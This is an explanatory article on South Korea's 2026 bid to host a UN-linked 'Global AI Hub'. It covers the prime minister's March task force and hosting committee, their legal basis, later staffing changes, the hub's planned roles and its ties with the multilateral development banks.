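# South Korea's UN AI Hub Task Force and Hosting Committee of March 2026

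## The UN's separate AI programmes and the origin of South Korea's bid

On March 10, 2026, South Korean Prime Minister Kim Min-seok convened the first meeting of a government-wide task force to bring a "UN AI Hub" to the country. The planned hub, now officially called the Global AI Hub, would be a platform where UN agencies and other international organisations work together on artificial intelligence. The meeting made the bid official, and participants decided to form a hosting committee chaired by the prime minister.

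The platform South Korea was bidding to host did not yet exist. According to MLex's *South Korea to initiate, host platform to coordinate AI issues* (2026), a news service's summary of that day's statement from the prime minister's office, the government meant to lead the platform's creation and host its headquarters. The task force would support South Korea in discussions about setting up the platform within the UN. The office hoped that UN agencies would share AI infrastructure and run joint projects on global problems, since they now mostly pursue such projects separately.

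### How UN agencies work on AI

Much of the UN's work happens in bodies that run themselves. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards for communications, each have their own founding treaty, and their member states choose the head and approve the budget. The ITU and the ILO are older than the UN. The World Food Programme (WFP) and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) are less independent because they come under the General Assembly, but each has its own governing board and raises its own money from donors.

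The UN Secretary-General can convene the heads of these bodies but cannot order the ILO to merge its AI work with the WHO's. A government that wants to bring several of them together in one place has to persuade each one separately. Diplomacy Beyond reported that Kim Min-seok met separately with the heads of the ILO, the WHO and the International Organization for Migration (IOM) in March 2026, before a signing with six agencies in Geneva.

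*South Korea’s UN AI Push Enters a New Phase* (2026), an analysis by the Busan news outlet Breeze in Busan, describes each UN agency's AI work as following its own field. The WFP applies AI to logistics and food security, the ILO deals with automation's effect on jobs, the WHO works on regulation and responsible use in health systems, and the IOM is concerned with identity and with data about people who cross borders.

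UNDP has a programme with a similar name but separate from the Korean project, the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome, which builds public-private partnerships to apply AI to development. Korean politicians have taken an interest in it. According to UNDP's *South Korea Governor of Chungcheongnam-do Province visits the AI Hub* (2026), the governor went to Rome in August 2026 to learn how the partnerships work. The Rome hub pairs one agency with one host government, which is much simpler to arrange than what South Korea plans.

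The UN already has some ways to coordinate this work. The ITU, based in Geneva, leads AI for Good, a network and regular gathering that links dozens of UN agencies with outside partners. The General Assembly has also created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose experts assess the evidence on AI's current and possible effects, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss rules for AI with companies, researchers and civil society.

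A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 established the Dialogue. According to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026), the Assembly's president chose South Korea's ambassador, Cha Ji-hoon, and the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis to lead preparations for the session of May 3–4, 2027. Edaily's *韓 주재 유엔 'AI 글로벌 대화' 준비 시동…첫 협의에 100여명 참석* (2026) reports that more than 100 people attended the first consultation. The co-chairmanship is separate from the hub, and the ambassador is not the lawmaker Cha Ji-ho, who is discussed below.

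The panel assesses evidence, the Dialogue is for debate, and AI for Good brings people together. Breeze in Busan argued that South Korea's opportunity lay in more practical work, such as training, demonstration projects and applied work across agencies, and that the country could not plausibly replace Geneva. Replacing Geneva does seem implausible, if only because the ILO, the WHO, the ITU and the IOM all have their headquarters there.

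Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids* (2026) reports a bleaker view of the UN from South Korean officials. They said its agencies had no AI experts and gave AI too little attention because they were competing with one another and short of money after the United States suspended funding. The rivalry and the funding shortage are plausible. The lack of experts is hard to reconcile with the WFP's AI work or with AI for Good, which the ITU was running long before the bid. That claim also suited South Korea's bid, which included a ready-made, two-stage plan for the agencies' AI work.

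### The South Korean offices and the two kinds of agreement

South Korea's elected president is head of state and government, sets the direction of policy and represents the country abroad. The prime minister, whom the president appoints with the National Assembly's consent, coordinates the ministries and chairs bodies that include several of them. Prime Minister Kim Min-seok had done this for AI before the hub was proposed. MLex's *South Korean ministers hold inaugural AI meeting* (2025) reports that Kim chaired a new forum of about 20 ministers and senior officials in November 2025, and that the science minister was expected to chair later sessions.

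The Ministry of Science and ICT is in charge of AI policy. Its minister, Bae Gyeong-hun, is also a deputy prime minister. According to Digital Today's *Bae Gyeong-hun to serve as full-time deputy chair*, he has been deputy chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, which steers AI policy across government, since May 2026. The ministry leads on 121 of the 326 policy recommendations in the national AI action plan of February 2026, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). The education ministry leads on the second most, with 32.

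The science ministry shares the work on the hub with the finance and foreign ministries. In July 2026, the three ministries jointly briefed diplomats from some 60 countries (이, 2026, *정부, 주한 외교단에 '글로벌 AI 허브' 합동 브리핑…60여개국 참석*).

At the end of March 2026, South Korea had a letter of intent for the AI hub but no headquarters agreement. A letter of intent is a signed, non-binding statement of willingness to cooperate. A headquarters agreement is a binding agreement between a host state and an international organisation that sets the organisation's legal status, immunities and working conditions in the country. South Korea has concluded one before, for the Green Climate Fund, an international fund for climate projects in poorer countries that is based in Songdo.

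### The 2024 party committee

In late May 2026, Asia Business Daily published the fullest account of the idea's origin, drawing on sources in the presidential office, the government and the Democratic Party, most of them unnamed. According to these sources, Lee Jae-myung, then party leader and now president, instructed the lawmaker Cha Ji-ho in 2024 to develop an AI strategy, and the party set up a Future Governance Committee that November. Cha knew senior UN officials from his years as a professor at the University of Manchester and with Doctors Without Borders. He and fellow member Kim Woo-chang, a professor at KAIST, South Korea's leading science and technology university, drafted a plan for an alliance of UN agencies.

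The committee of November 2024 was an opposition party's policy group, so it had no ministry behind it and could not negotiate with a UN agency on South Korea's behalf. Yoon Suk Yeol of the rival People Power Party was then president, and Lee did not win the presidency until June 2025. The English version of the article, a machine-assisted translation, wrongly describes Lee as leader of the ruling party in 2024. According to the same article, Cha attended rallies for Yoon's impeachment by day and worked on AI strategy by night.

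It is hard to judge how much the committee had in writing. Asia Business Daily cited no document from 2024 in which the committee proposed an alliance of UN agencies. The people who told the story had reason to trace a diplomatic success back to an instruction from the president, and they told it days after a launch ceremony, in an article that treats the bid as already won.

In April 2026 Lee awarded Cha a plaque of appreciation for contributions to "AI basic society" policy, the government's programme for using AI to secure people's welfare. This public recognition is some evidence that Cha helped develop the president's wider AI policy, but it doesn't show when the UN became part of it.

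### The APEC summit and the Asia-Pacific AI Center

The same sources named as the direct trigger a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of 21 economies around the Pacific. Its leaders met in the South Korean city of Gyeongju from October 31 to November 1, 2025. According to Asia Business Daily, their joint declaration provided for an Asia-Pacific AI Center in South Korea, the first international AI body in the country. An unnamed APEC official recalled that some countries had opposed it, and credited the agreement to all-night work by Oh Hyun-joo, a deputy director of the National Security Office, which advises the president.

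The APEC texts support only part of this. The Gyeongju Declaration, issued at the end of the summit, endorses a companion document, the APEC AI Initiative, but does not mention a center (APEC, 2025). The APEC AI Initiative mentions it in a paragraph on regional capacity building, where the leaders "acknowledge Korea's decision as host economy to establish an Asia-Pacific AI Center" (APEC, 2025). They add that the center will be "self-funded and independently operated by Korea", and in the same sentence they acknowledge similar efforts by other economies.

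The leaders took note of Seoul's own decision, which is much less than agreeing to place an international body in South Korea. APEC did not found the center, does not pay for it and will not run it. The center's purpose is regional, covering AI training, innovation and information sharing, but it is legally and financially a South Korean institution. The presidential office's description at the time was closer to this. In Asia Business Daily's *Significance of Presenting a Comprehensive Direction for Cooperation on Global Economic Issues*, the office listed the center among South Korea's own policies that the Initiative reflected. Its larger claim was that both the United States and China had joined the leaders' agreement on AI, the first of its kind.

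The account of that night may still be true, since the clause is so carefully worded on who pays and who operates that it looks like a response to an objection. Financial News (2025) reported that negotiators finished the declaration only six hours before Lee announced it, after disagreements over wording, but the disagreements it described concerned trade and the World Trade Organization. The unnamed official is the only source for a dispute over the AI center.

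According to the same account, people in the presidential office began to think after Gyeongju that South Korea could also attract the AI functions of other international organisations. Kim Woo-chang, by then presidential secretary for AI policy, proposed gathering all of them in the country. The task force under the prime minister followed, with Kim and Cha as its coordinators.

Bidding for a hub of UN agencies was a bigger step than opening the Asia-Pacific AI Center. South Korea could open the Center on its own decision and with its own money, but the hub needs the consent of each agency and some of its staff, and running it independently would defeat its purpose. The summit may well have given officials the confidence to try, but it gave them no practice in persuading an international organisation to move.

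The government's published plans also give little sign of a bid to host the UN's AI work. In the action plan of February 2026, the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) asked the science ministry to draw up plans by the end of June for the Asia-Pacific AI Center and for a district tentatively named the "Asia-Pacific AI hub special district". The district would offer visas, start-up space, computing, data and lighter regulation to AI specialists, start-ups and large technology companies. These are industrial policy measures, intended to make South Korea the AI hub of the APEC region. The plan's chapter on global AI treats the UN as a forum where the foreign ministry should put forward Korean initiatives, and does not propose bringing UN agencies' AI work to South Korea.

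Weeks later the prime minister was chairing a task force on the UN AI hub. The most likely reason the main AI plan left out the bid is that the committee had a draft ready in November 2025, the month the summit closed, and Kim's proposal came afterwards. If so, the bid went from an idea inside the presidential office to a government-wide project in about four months at most.

### From "UN AI Hub" to "Global AI Hub"

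The tentative name "UN AI Hub", in use on March 10, 2026, may have changed to "Global AI Hub" within two weeks. Asia Business Daily's May article included a news agency photograph of Kim Woo-chang reporting to a meeting at the government complex in Seoul on March 24. The caption calls the meeting the "Global AI Hub Attraction Committee", a literal translation of the hosting committee's name. However, the English caption is a translation from two months later and may not reflect the name used at the time.

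The new name was official by May 21. Kim Min-seok and nine international organisations declared a vision for the "Global AI Hub" at a ceremony in Seoul, according to Digital Today's *South Korea declares Global AI Hub vision with nine international organisations*. The agencies also used the name, as in ITU's notice of the event, *Launch of the Global AI Hub* (2026).

It is unclear why the government changed the name. One possible reason is that the partners had grown to include five multilateral development banks, which lend to poorer countries and are mostly outside the UN. The banks joined the May statement, but if the March caption is right, the new name came before their involvement was public. The government may instead have been cautious, because "UN AI Hub" sounds like a body that the UN has decided to create, and in March 2026 South Korea had at most a non-binding letter from some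 UN agencies. This explanation fits the dates better, but it is also a guess.

The old name still appears in the press. A July column, ETNews' *[AI와 디지털전환] 유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'* (2026), combined the old and new names into "UN Global AI Hub" and called the project a "Geneva of the AI age". A week earlier, *'글로벌 AI 허브' 입지 선정 시동…전국 지자체 유치 경쟁 본격화* (박, 2026) still described the core of the project as attracting the AI functions of UN bodies, which repeats Kim Woo-chang's proposal almost word for word.

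The new name also has a second meaning that the old one lacked. It can refer to a platform shared by several international organisations or to a country with a strong AI industry. 최 (2026) reported in *李대통령, UN총회서 '건설적 기여국 연대' 제안…“글로벌 AI허브 조성* that Lee's speech to the General Assembly in New York on September 22, 2026, included a blueprint for growing South Korea itself into a global AI hub. The lawmaker Cha Ji-ho connected the two meanings in the May article, arguing that designing global standards with UN agencies would open opportunities for Korean AI companies.

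## The task-force meeting of March 10 and the hosting committee

Before March 10, 2026, a few people in the presidential office and the Democratic Party handled the plan to bring UN agencies' AI work to South Korea. The prime minister's office announced the task force on March 10, the day it first met. MLex had published a summary of the office's Korean-language statement by 5:21 p.m. Seoul time.

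### What made the bid official

On March 10, South Korea's prime minister publicly committed the government to its plan to host the hub and gave a government-wide group the job of pursuing it. The platform itself did not yet exist, so the bid became official in a looser sense than a World Expo bid, which becomes official when a government files its candidacy with the organisation that awards the event.

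That was enough for the ministries to negotiate openly. A week later Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science and ICT, signed the letter of intent with six agencies in Geneva, according to Diplomacy Beyond's *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with Six UN Agencies* (2026). Kim was in Geneva for the signing, during a tour of the United States and Switzerland. The dates suggest that he wanted the task force in place before he left.

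In the same article, Kim called the hub part of South Korea's push to become a "global top 3 AI powerhouse", the Lee government's general goal for AI policy, and said he would chair a new committee devoted to the hub. The article does not date these remarks, but they fit March 10 best, since the participants decided on the committee that day and the passage still uses the tentative name "UN AI Hub". By linking the hub to that goal, Kim presented it as a gain in national standing, while MLex's summary of his office's statement is about shared infrastructure and global problems.

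It is less clear who attended the meeting. Diplomacy Beyond lists the lawmaker Cha Ji-ho, the presidential secretary Kim Woo-chang and officials from "relevant ministries" as accompanying the prime minister, but this could mean at the meeting or on the trip. MLex's summary doesn't give the participants, agenda or venue, but it calls the task force "pan-government", which implies more than two or three ministries. The science, finance and foreign ministries probably formed the core, since they briefed foreign diplomats on the hub in July.

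The meeting's known results were organisational, and decisions involving large costs were still pending in late May. According to Asia Business Daily, the government was then still choosing a city and negotiating with the UN over how many people the agencies would send and what share of the staff would be Korean.

### The two coordinators

Asia Business Daily describes how Kim Woo-chang and Cha Ji-ho, the task force's coordinators, divided the work. Cha went to see the UN officials he already knew. The foreign ministry used its network to arrange meetings between the government and the international organisations. Kim advised on strategy from the presidential office, together with Oh Hyun-joo of the National Security Office, whom the article describes as an expert in negotiating with international organisations.

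The prime minister, Cha or the foreign ministry would meet an organisation late at night, and Kim Woo-chang would rework the strategy with the presidential office at dawn. Time zones probably explain much of this routine, since a working afternoon in Geneva in mid-March runs from about 9 p.m. to 2 a.m. in Seoul.

Neither coordinator worked for the prime minister. Kim Woo-chang is on the president's staff, and Cha is a member of the National Assembly, so the prime minister could not give Cha orders and Cha could not sign anything on South Korea's behalf. MLex's summary calls the task force a government body, but Asia Business Daily's description of it as a joint effort of the government, the ruling party and the presidential office fits the two coordinators better.

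The arrangement helped while the talks were moving fast, because Kim Woo-chang could take a question to the president's office overnight and Cha had contacts that a ministry would have needed time to build. But the arrangement also made the bid depend on two people who could leave their posts.

How much of the negotiating Cha did is uncertain. Asia Business Daily credits Cha's side with leading the negotiations, but the passage relies on an official from Cha's office. The foreign ministry arranged meetings and the science ministry's vice minister signed the letter, so both ministries could also be credited with a large share of the work.

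### The committee's members and its meeting of March 24

The "Attraction Committee" of the English translation is 유치위원회 in Korean, the usual term for a body that campaigns to win an event or institution for the country. Busan's bid for the 2030 World Expo, which lost to Riyadh in 2023, also had one, co-chaired by the prime minister and the head of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry. The name fits the committee's job of winning the hub but does not indicate who would run the hub afterwards.

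The hosting committee met on March 24, two weeks after the decision to form it, and heard Kim Woo-chang report on progress and future plans for the hub. Given how little time had passed, this may well have been the committee's first meeting. The letter of intent had been signed in Geneva a week earlier and was presumably the main progress to report. The Asia Business Daily photograph caption that records the meeting does not name a chair, list those present or mention any decision.

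If it was, the government had already signed the letter of intent before the committee first met, and the task force had done the negotiating. The task force also continued afterwards. In late May, Asia Business Daily described the task force, not the committee, as making the final preparations for a launch in 2027. Most likely, the task force handled the talks, while the committee heard reports and settled questions that needed several ministers.

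The committee's membership is mostly unknown. MLex, Diplomacy Beyond and Asia Business Daily name none of its government members or private advisers. South Korean committees of this kind usually combine ministers, who serve because of their office, with outside experts, whom the government appoints for a fixed term to advise and sometimes vote. If the hosting committee follows this pattern, it would include at least the science, finance and foreign ministers, with advisers from universities and AI companies. Kim Woo-chang's report on March 24 looks like staff work and does not show that he was a member.

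### What a prime-ministerial directive can and cannot do

The government intended a prime-ministerial directive (국무총리훈령) to be the committee's legal basis. The same three outlets do not give its title, date or text. If the directive was in force when the committee met, Kim Min-seok issued it between March 10 and March 24.

A directive is a standing instruction that rests on the prime minister's constitutional authority to direct the ministries on the president's orders. It can set up a committee, appoint ministers to it, give each ministry a task and require reports. A civil servant who ignores a directive risks disciplinary action. A directive creates no duties for citizens or companies, and courts do not normally treat it as law.

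English translations sometimes confuse the directive with the prime minister's ordinance (총리령), which does have the force of law. The main differences between the instruments are these:

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The National Assembly | Everyone, including the government | The National Assembly |
| Presidential decree | The president, after discussion in the State Council (the cabinet) | Everyone, within the limits of the statutes | The president, again through the State Council |
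| Prime minister's ordinance | The prime minister | Everyone, within the limits of statutes and decrees | The prime minister |
| Prime-ministerial directive | The prime minister | Ministries and other bodies under the prime minister's direction | The prime minister |

The main advantage of a directive is speed. The government normally must publish drafts of statutes and decrees for at least 40 days of public comment, and a statute must then pass the National Assembly. The hosting committee met 14 days after the decision to create it. An ordinary decree would have taken until late April at the earliest, well after the signing in Geneva.

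The drawback of a directive is its limited reach. It binds the science, finance and foreign ministries, but not the president's staff, a lawmaker such as Cha, or UN agencies. Elected mayors and governors have their own powers under the law on local government. Many of them want the hub for their own region, so they have good reason to cooperate with a committee that might favour their city, but they have no legal duty to do so.

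A directive cannot commit new money either. The National Assembly decides the budget, and the government needs its consent in advance for contracts that commit the state to spending outside the budget. The committee can agree that the finance ministry should request funds, and ministries can use money they already have for the purpose. The 500 million won for choosing a site came from a supplementary budget that the Assembly passed in April, as 박 reported. A promise to pay for a UN agency's offices or staff for many years would need more than the committee's approval.

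Similarly, the committee can borrow civil servants from the ministries, but permanent new posts usually require amending the presidential decree that sets a ministry's structure.

The prime minister's directive belongs to the office, so it stays in force when the prime minister leaves, and the successor becomes chair of the committee without any new decision. The successor can also close the committee by repealing the directive, without asking the National Assembly or the State Council. Directives usually have an expiry date or a date for review.

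### The APEC committee and the National AI Strategy Committee

South Korea's preparations for the APEC summit in Gyeongju are evidence that a committee under the prime minister can survive even a change of ruling party. In 2024, then Prime Minister Han Duck-soo pressed the ministries, the province and the city to speed up their preparations, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Han also planned to chair a committee meeting that September to settle the basic plan for the summit. President Yoon was later impeached and removed, and his party lost the election that followed.

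The committee continued under Kim Min-seok. He chaired its eighth meeting, the first since he took office, on September 5, 2025, as the ministry reported in *Prime Minister Kim Min-seok Chairs 8th Meeting* (2025). By then he had inspected the preparations in Gyeongju four times. The committee reviewed the construction work, the gala dinner, security, arrivals and departures, and the business events.

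According to the ministry's release, Prime Minister Kim instructed the foreign ministry and other ministries to set up a task force on the ground in Gyeongju. The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry and the provincial government are not his subordinates, so he asked for their cooperation and urged the chamber's chairman, Chey Tae-won, to take the lead on the business events. Private business's job on that committee was to bring in companies and investors.

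The hosting committee could use Kim's methods from Gyeongju, but its task was much less definite. The APEC committee was preparing a summit that South Korea had already agreed to host, with a fixed date and foreign leaders due to attend, and no new government could sensibly have dropped it. The hosting committee first had to win over the agencies and work out with them what the hub would be. In March 2026, no foreign partner could hold it to a deadline. That May, a joint declaration with nine organisations made the plan more embarrassing to abandon, but South Korea could still legally do so.

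The National AI Strategy Committee, which President Lee chairs, has a much stronger legal position. A presidential decree established it in its present form on September 4, 2025, replacing the earlier National AI Committee, as the law firm Shin & Kim explained in *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025). The decree raised the number of members from 45 to 50 and vice chairs from one to three, and made the private-sector vice chair a full-time post. It also added more ministers, including those for defence, health and labour.

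More important for a comparison with the hosting committee, the decree gave the strategy committee the power to deliberate and decide on national AI strategy, coordinate AI policies and projects between ministries, and check whether the ministries carry them out. Shin & Kim expected the committee to go well beyond its predecessor's advisory role. A new council of chief AI officers, drawn from vice ministers and the deputy heads of local governments, also linked the committee to local government.

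The National AI Strategy Committee became a statutory body in January 2026, when the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, took effect. Digital Today's *National AI Strategy Committee releases 8 months of results* reports that it has 10 subcommittees, two special committees and a task force. A future president would now need the National Assembly to change the law to abolish it, whereas a future prime minister could abolish the hosting committee on their own.

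The government could have given the hub to this existing committee, which already had the power to coordinate ministries. Its reasons for not doing so are unknown. One possible reason is that a committee of 50 is badly suited to fast-changing negotiations. Another is that the work needed a senior politician, such as Kim Min-seok, who could travel to the agencies' headquarters and had just prepared an international summit. Either would explain why the government accepted a weaker legal basis for the hosting committee.

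### The new prime minister and the changes since June 2026

Kim Min-seok remained prime minister for less than four months after the March 10 meeting. In early June President Lee nominated Han Seong-sook to succeed him. She was the minister for small and medium-sized businesses and a former chief executive of Naver, South Korea's largest internet company. The News International's *South Korea picks former Naver CEO to lead its AI transformation* (2026) describes her as "not a career politician". Han took office on July 1. At her first official engagement, a meeting with the ministers concerned with AI, she called for a faster shift to AI, as 양 reported in *韓총리 "AI 전환 속도감 있게…지역균형발전과 대·중소기업 동반성장 기대"* (2026).

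If the committee has kept the form set at the March meeting, Han has chaired it since that day. She was still prime minister on September 8, when she spoke at the government complex in Seoul about relocating public institutions, according to Herald Economy's *한 총리 "행정·공공기관 이전, 시대적 과제…추진 계획 수립 만전"* (2026). She was very probably still in office in early December, since a successor would have needed the National Assembly's consent. There is less evidence that she has been active as the committee's chair. The July and September occasions were not meetings of the hosting committee, and she would formally remain its chair even if it were inactive.

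Meanwhile, more of the daily work was moving to the ministries. On June 30, the day before Han took office, 박 reported that the government was setting up a new unit for the hub. The science ministry and the National Information Society Agency, a public body that runs digital and AI projects for the government, were to lead the site selection. The change was sensible. Kim Woo-chang and Cha had been well placed to persuade the heads of agencies, but comparing sites and preparing budgets takes permanent staff. A unit inside the government also depends less on any one official or politician staying in their post.

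Ha Jung-woo, the president's senior secretary for AI, and Lim Moon-young, a vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, both left in April and May to run in by-elections, according to 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*. Kim Woo-chang, who coordinated the bid, holds a post under the senior secretary and so had no permanent superior for several months. During that time, the government held the May declaration and began to look for a site. 장 found that the science ministry had taken over much of the coordination of AI policy in the meantime.

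On August 30 the presidential office named replacements, nominating Lee Hae-min, a lawmaker and former Google employee, as senior secretary. Ha returned as full-time vice chair of the strategy committee and started the next day, according to Financial News' *Rapid policy decisions, active coordination on key issues* (2026). Jang said the presidential office would coordinate the ministries, the strategy committee would work on long-term plans with industry and researchers, and the science ministry would carry out the projects.

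장 also reported that the industry worries that unclear boundaries between the offices could lead several of them to review the same project and slow down decisions. The hub is more exposed to this than most projects because, besides those three offices, it involves the prime minister's hosting committee, the finance and foreign ministries and the task force. The bid moved quickly in March because a few people could settle things overnight, and that pace would be hard to keep with so many offices involved.

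On December 2, at a meeting in the Seoul Square building, the National AI Strategy Committee launched another body with a similar name, a task force on global strategic cooperation in AI led by Ha (이, 2026, *국가AI위, 글로벌 AI 전략협력 TF 출범…하정우 부위원장 리더 맡아 대외협력 가동*). The task force is meant to run a nationwide system for cooperating with other countries on AI. It is separate from the task force of March 10, and it is unclear whether it will take over any of the work on the hub. The prime minister does not direct it, because a committee under the president created it.

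## What the hub is meant to do

On March 10, 2026, the prime minister's office first described the hub as having two aims, shared AI infrastructure and joint projects. Eight days later, Kim Min-seok told the Swiss president by phone that it was an international programme to advance discussion of AI technology, rules and education, according to Diplomacy Beyond. In April, Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Presents Plaque of Appreciation to Jiho Cha* defined it as a Korean-led platform where international organisations, companies and universities carry out joint projects. In late November, 김's *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화…다음달 16일 AI 협의체 출범* (2026) described it as a campus with resident staff from international organisations.

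These descriptions are compatible, but shared infrastructure would cost far more because it needs computers, engineers and years of maintenance. Discussing rules takes little more than offices and a travel budget.

### What "infrastructure" covers

AI infrastructure usually means computing power and the data and software around it. The March summaries of the plan don't define the term, and the details come from later accounts. The declaration of May 2026 lists data and AI models among the things to share. The plan that South Korean negotiators put to the agencies also includes specialist staff. Catherine Russell, the head of the UN children's agency, UNICEF, told Park (2026) that she wanted her agency to have a "formal staff presence within the Hub", in *UNICEF executive director visits Seoul to discuss AI hub partnership*.

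Computing power is probably the most expensive item and the one with the least information available. Digital Today's account of the May declaration mentions sharing data, models and demonstration cases, but not computing.

South Korea has computing power that it could lend. More than 10,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, are reserved for government-led projects, according to the OECD. Universities, research institutions and companies can apply for time on them through a single online system. The OECD does not list UN agencies among those that can apply.

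The most specific proposal comes from the Gwangju Institute, a policy research body in one of the cities that want the hub. Asia Business Daily's *Gwangju Should Leap Forward as a Hub for International Cooperation* reports that the institute suggested a platform to support UN agencies' data management and AI training. The institute cited Gwangju's national AI data center, which has more than 2,500 advanced GPUs, though companies, universities and research institutes already use them. The proposal promotes Gwangju as the host and is not government policy.

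South Korea already has a public service called "AI Hub", which is easy to confuse with the new project. According to the OECD's *AI Hub* (2026), it has offered AI training datasets to researchers, small companies and students since 2017. The science ministry and the National Information Society Agency run this service and also lead the site selection for the UN hub, but there is no sign yet that they plan to connect the two.

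### The two-stage plan

According to Asia Business Daily, the negotiators planned for the UN to first build a joint AI platform, with specialist staff working as a single group. Each agency would then apply AI to its own projects.

The order makes economic sense. An agency working alone has to hire its own engineers, buy computing time and write its own rules for testing a model, and much of that cost is the same whether it builds one tool or ten. If nine organisations share those costs, the smaller ones can afford tools they could not build alone. But the agencies have to contribute staff and data at the start and see most of the benefit later, so one that is short of money may prefer to wait until the others have built the platform.

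The plan also only partly fits the March aims. The prime minister's office spoke of joint projects, but in the second stage each agency works on its own. It is also unclear who would build the platform. Asia Business Daily reported that the UN would, but in the March statement South Korea was to lead its creation. Whoever builds the platform would probably choose the suppliers and control access.

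The agencies' interests give some idea of what the second stage could contain. President Lee told ILO head Gilbert Houngbo that job replacement by AI would become a major global issue and that he had high expectations of the ILO's role, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Tells ILO Director-General*. Houngbo replied that the ILO was ready to take part in the hub. Russell told Park that UNICEF is exploring systems that predict humanitarian crises before they fully develop, and digital services that bring health care and education to children in remote areas.

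UNICEF's interest in prediction is a good argument for the first stage. A system that warns of crises for children needs much of the same data on weather, food prices and conflict as one that warns the WFP of hunger, so the two agencies would duplicate work if they prepared that data separately.

### The three roles of May 2026

The May declaration gave the hub three roles. Digital Today describes them as follows:

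- promoting the use of AI in developing countries through policy, and drawing up technical standards and guidelines
- building cooperation between organisations and countries, which includes sharing data, models and demonstration cases
- developing tools and models and trying them out in real use

The work on tools continues the joint projects of March, and the cooperation role includes what is left of the other March aim, shared infrastructure. The policy and standards role was not one of the March aims. The hub would have the least authority in this role, because governments decide whether to follow a guideline and the ITU already sets technical standards through its member states. The hub could usefully test draft standards in practice and pass the results to the ITU, but issuing its own standards would mostly cause confusion.

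The government presents the hub partly as development aid. Before the 2026 World Health Assembly, the WHO's annual meeting, Asia Business Daily reported that the health minister would list the hub among South Korea's main health aid initiatives.

South Korea also has a commercial interest. Lee said in San Francisco in July that the country would build cooperation networks "to create new AI markets", according to Daum's *Lee’s San Francisco declaration casts Korea as hub*. The article mentions the hub in the same context.

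In his July 2026 ETNews column, *유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'*, Kim Dong-hwan, the head of the South Korean AI company 42Maru, argued that the hub could end up as a diplomatic symbol if it had no connection to domestic industry. He wanted South Korean companies and research institutes to carry out the hub's public projects and trials, and companies to have a separate route into international public procurement.

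Kim runs a company that might benefit, and his proposal would be hard to carry out. UN agencies normally buy through open international tenders, so other members could reasonably object to a purchasing route reserved for the host's companies. His test of success is more useful. He expects people to judge the hub by the social problems it solves rather than by whether it owns powerful models.

### An illustration: mapping poor nutrition

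No project has yet gone through both stages, but an existing WFP project can show how they might work. The WFP uses AI to estimate and map where people are at risk of getting too few vitamins and minerals, according to ITU's *UN working group launches new AI resource hub*. *AI to Fight World Hunger* (Swanson, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who cannot afford a healthy diet at 2.7 billion. The rest of this example is hypothetical.

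In the first stage, the WFP would contribute its surveys of what households eat. The WHO and UNICEF could add measurements of children's health and nutrition, and the World Bank could add surveys of household spending. The Food and Agriculture Organization, which collects much of the world's data on crops and food supply, is not one of the nine organisations in the May declaration, so the partners would have to use its published figures or make a separate arrangement with it. Specialists at the hub would match the datasets and train a model to estimate the risk in districts without a recent survey. South Korea would be the obvious supplier of computing power, though it has not publicly promised any.

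The WFP would take over in the second stage. Its office in one country would survey a few districts and compare the results with the model's estimates. If the estimates were good enough, staff could use them to decide where to send fortified food. The WFP would have to remain responsible for that decision, even though the hub had built the tool, because food would go to the wrong districts if the estimates were wrong.

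The WFP could pay for this trial from its donors' contributions, but spreading the tool is harder to pay for. A health ministry that wanted to run it would need computers, trained staff and money to update the data every year. A development bank could help with a loan or grant.

South Korea already has one documented AI project with a UN agency, which is much simpler than the hub. According to Asia Business Daily's *LG CNS to Develop and Donate Korea's First AI Legal Support Program*, LG CNS, the LG group's IT services company, agreed with the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, to build and donate a program for lawyers who represent refugees in South Korea. Separate AI agents would analyse asylum applications and interview records, translate, and draft legal documents. The program would then combine their work into a complaint in the format the court requires.

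Here one company builds and funds the tool for one agency in one country. The two partners did not need a shared platform or a bank, so the hub would have to offer more than an introduction to a South Korean company. It could probably do this best by helping others reuse the program, for instance if the IOM or a legal aid group in another country could adapt it without starting again.

### The link with the development banks

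In May, Finance Minister Koo Yun-cheol proposed connecting the hub with a second one, run by multilateral development banks, that would have "financial support functions". According to Digital Today, he said the partners would identify a need, develop and test a model, and then expand it through AI projects in developing countries. The proposal addresses a common problem with pilot projects, which often end when the first grant runs out.

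Five banks joined the May statement: the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the Central American Bank for Economic Integration. This did not commit them to finance anything. A development bank usually lends for a project at a government's request, and its board has to approve the loan. The hub could prepare projects that are easier to finance, but it could not decide what the banks finance.

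The World Bank opened the Korea-WBG Global Digital Knowledge Center in Songdo, a district of Incheon, on December 1, 2025, before the bid for the hub became public. The center's work covers digital and data infrastructure, public services, and the wider digital economy, according to the World Bank (2025). It offers governments reports, practical tools, technical guidance and training. The bank's vice president for digital, Sangbu Kim, also mentioned "targeted investments", but the center is mainly a source of advice. It could help a ministry design a project, but the ministry would still need a loan to pay for it.

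In October 2026, the World Bank held its AI and digital summit in Seoul, the first one held outside the United States. The science minister, Bae Gyeong-hun, told ministers and vice ministers from about 50 countries that the hub would launch soon, as 박 reported in *배경훈 "글로벌AI 허브 곧 출범"...50개국 앞에서 국제협력 구상 제시* (2026). The audience was well chosen, because officials like these would have to request the projects that the banks might finance.

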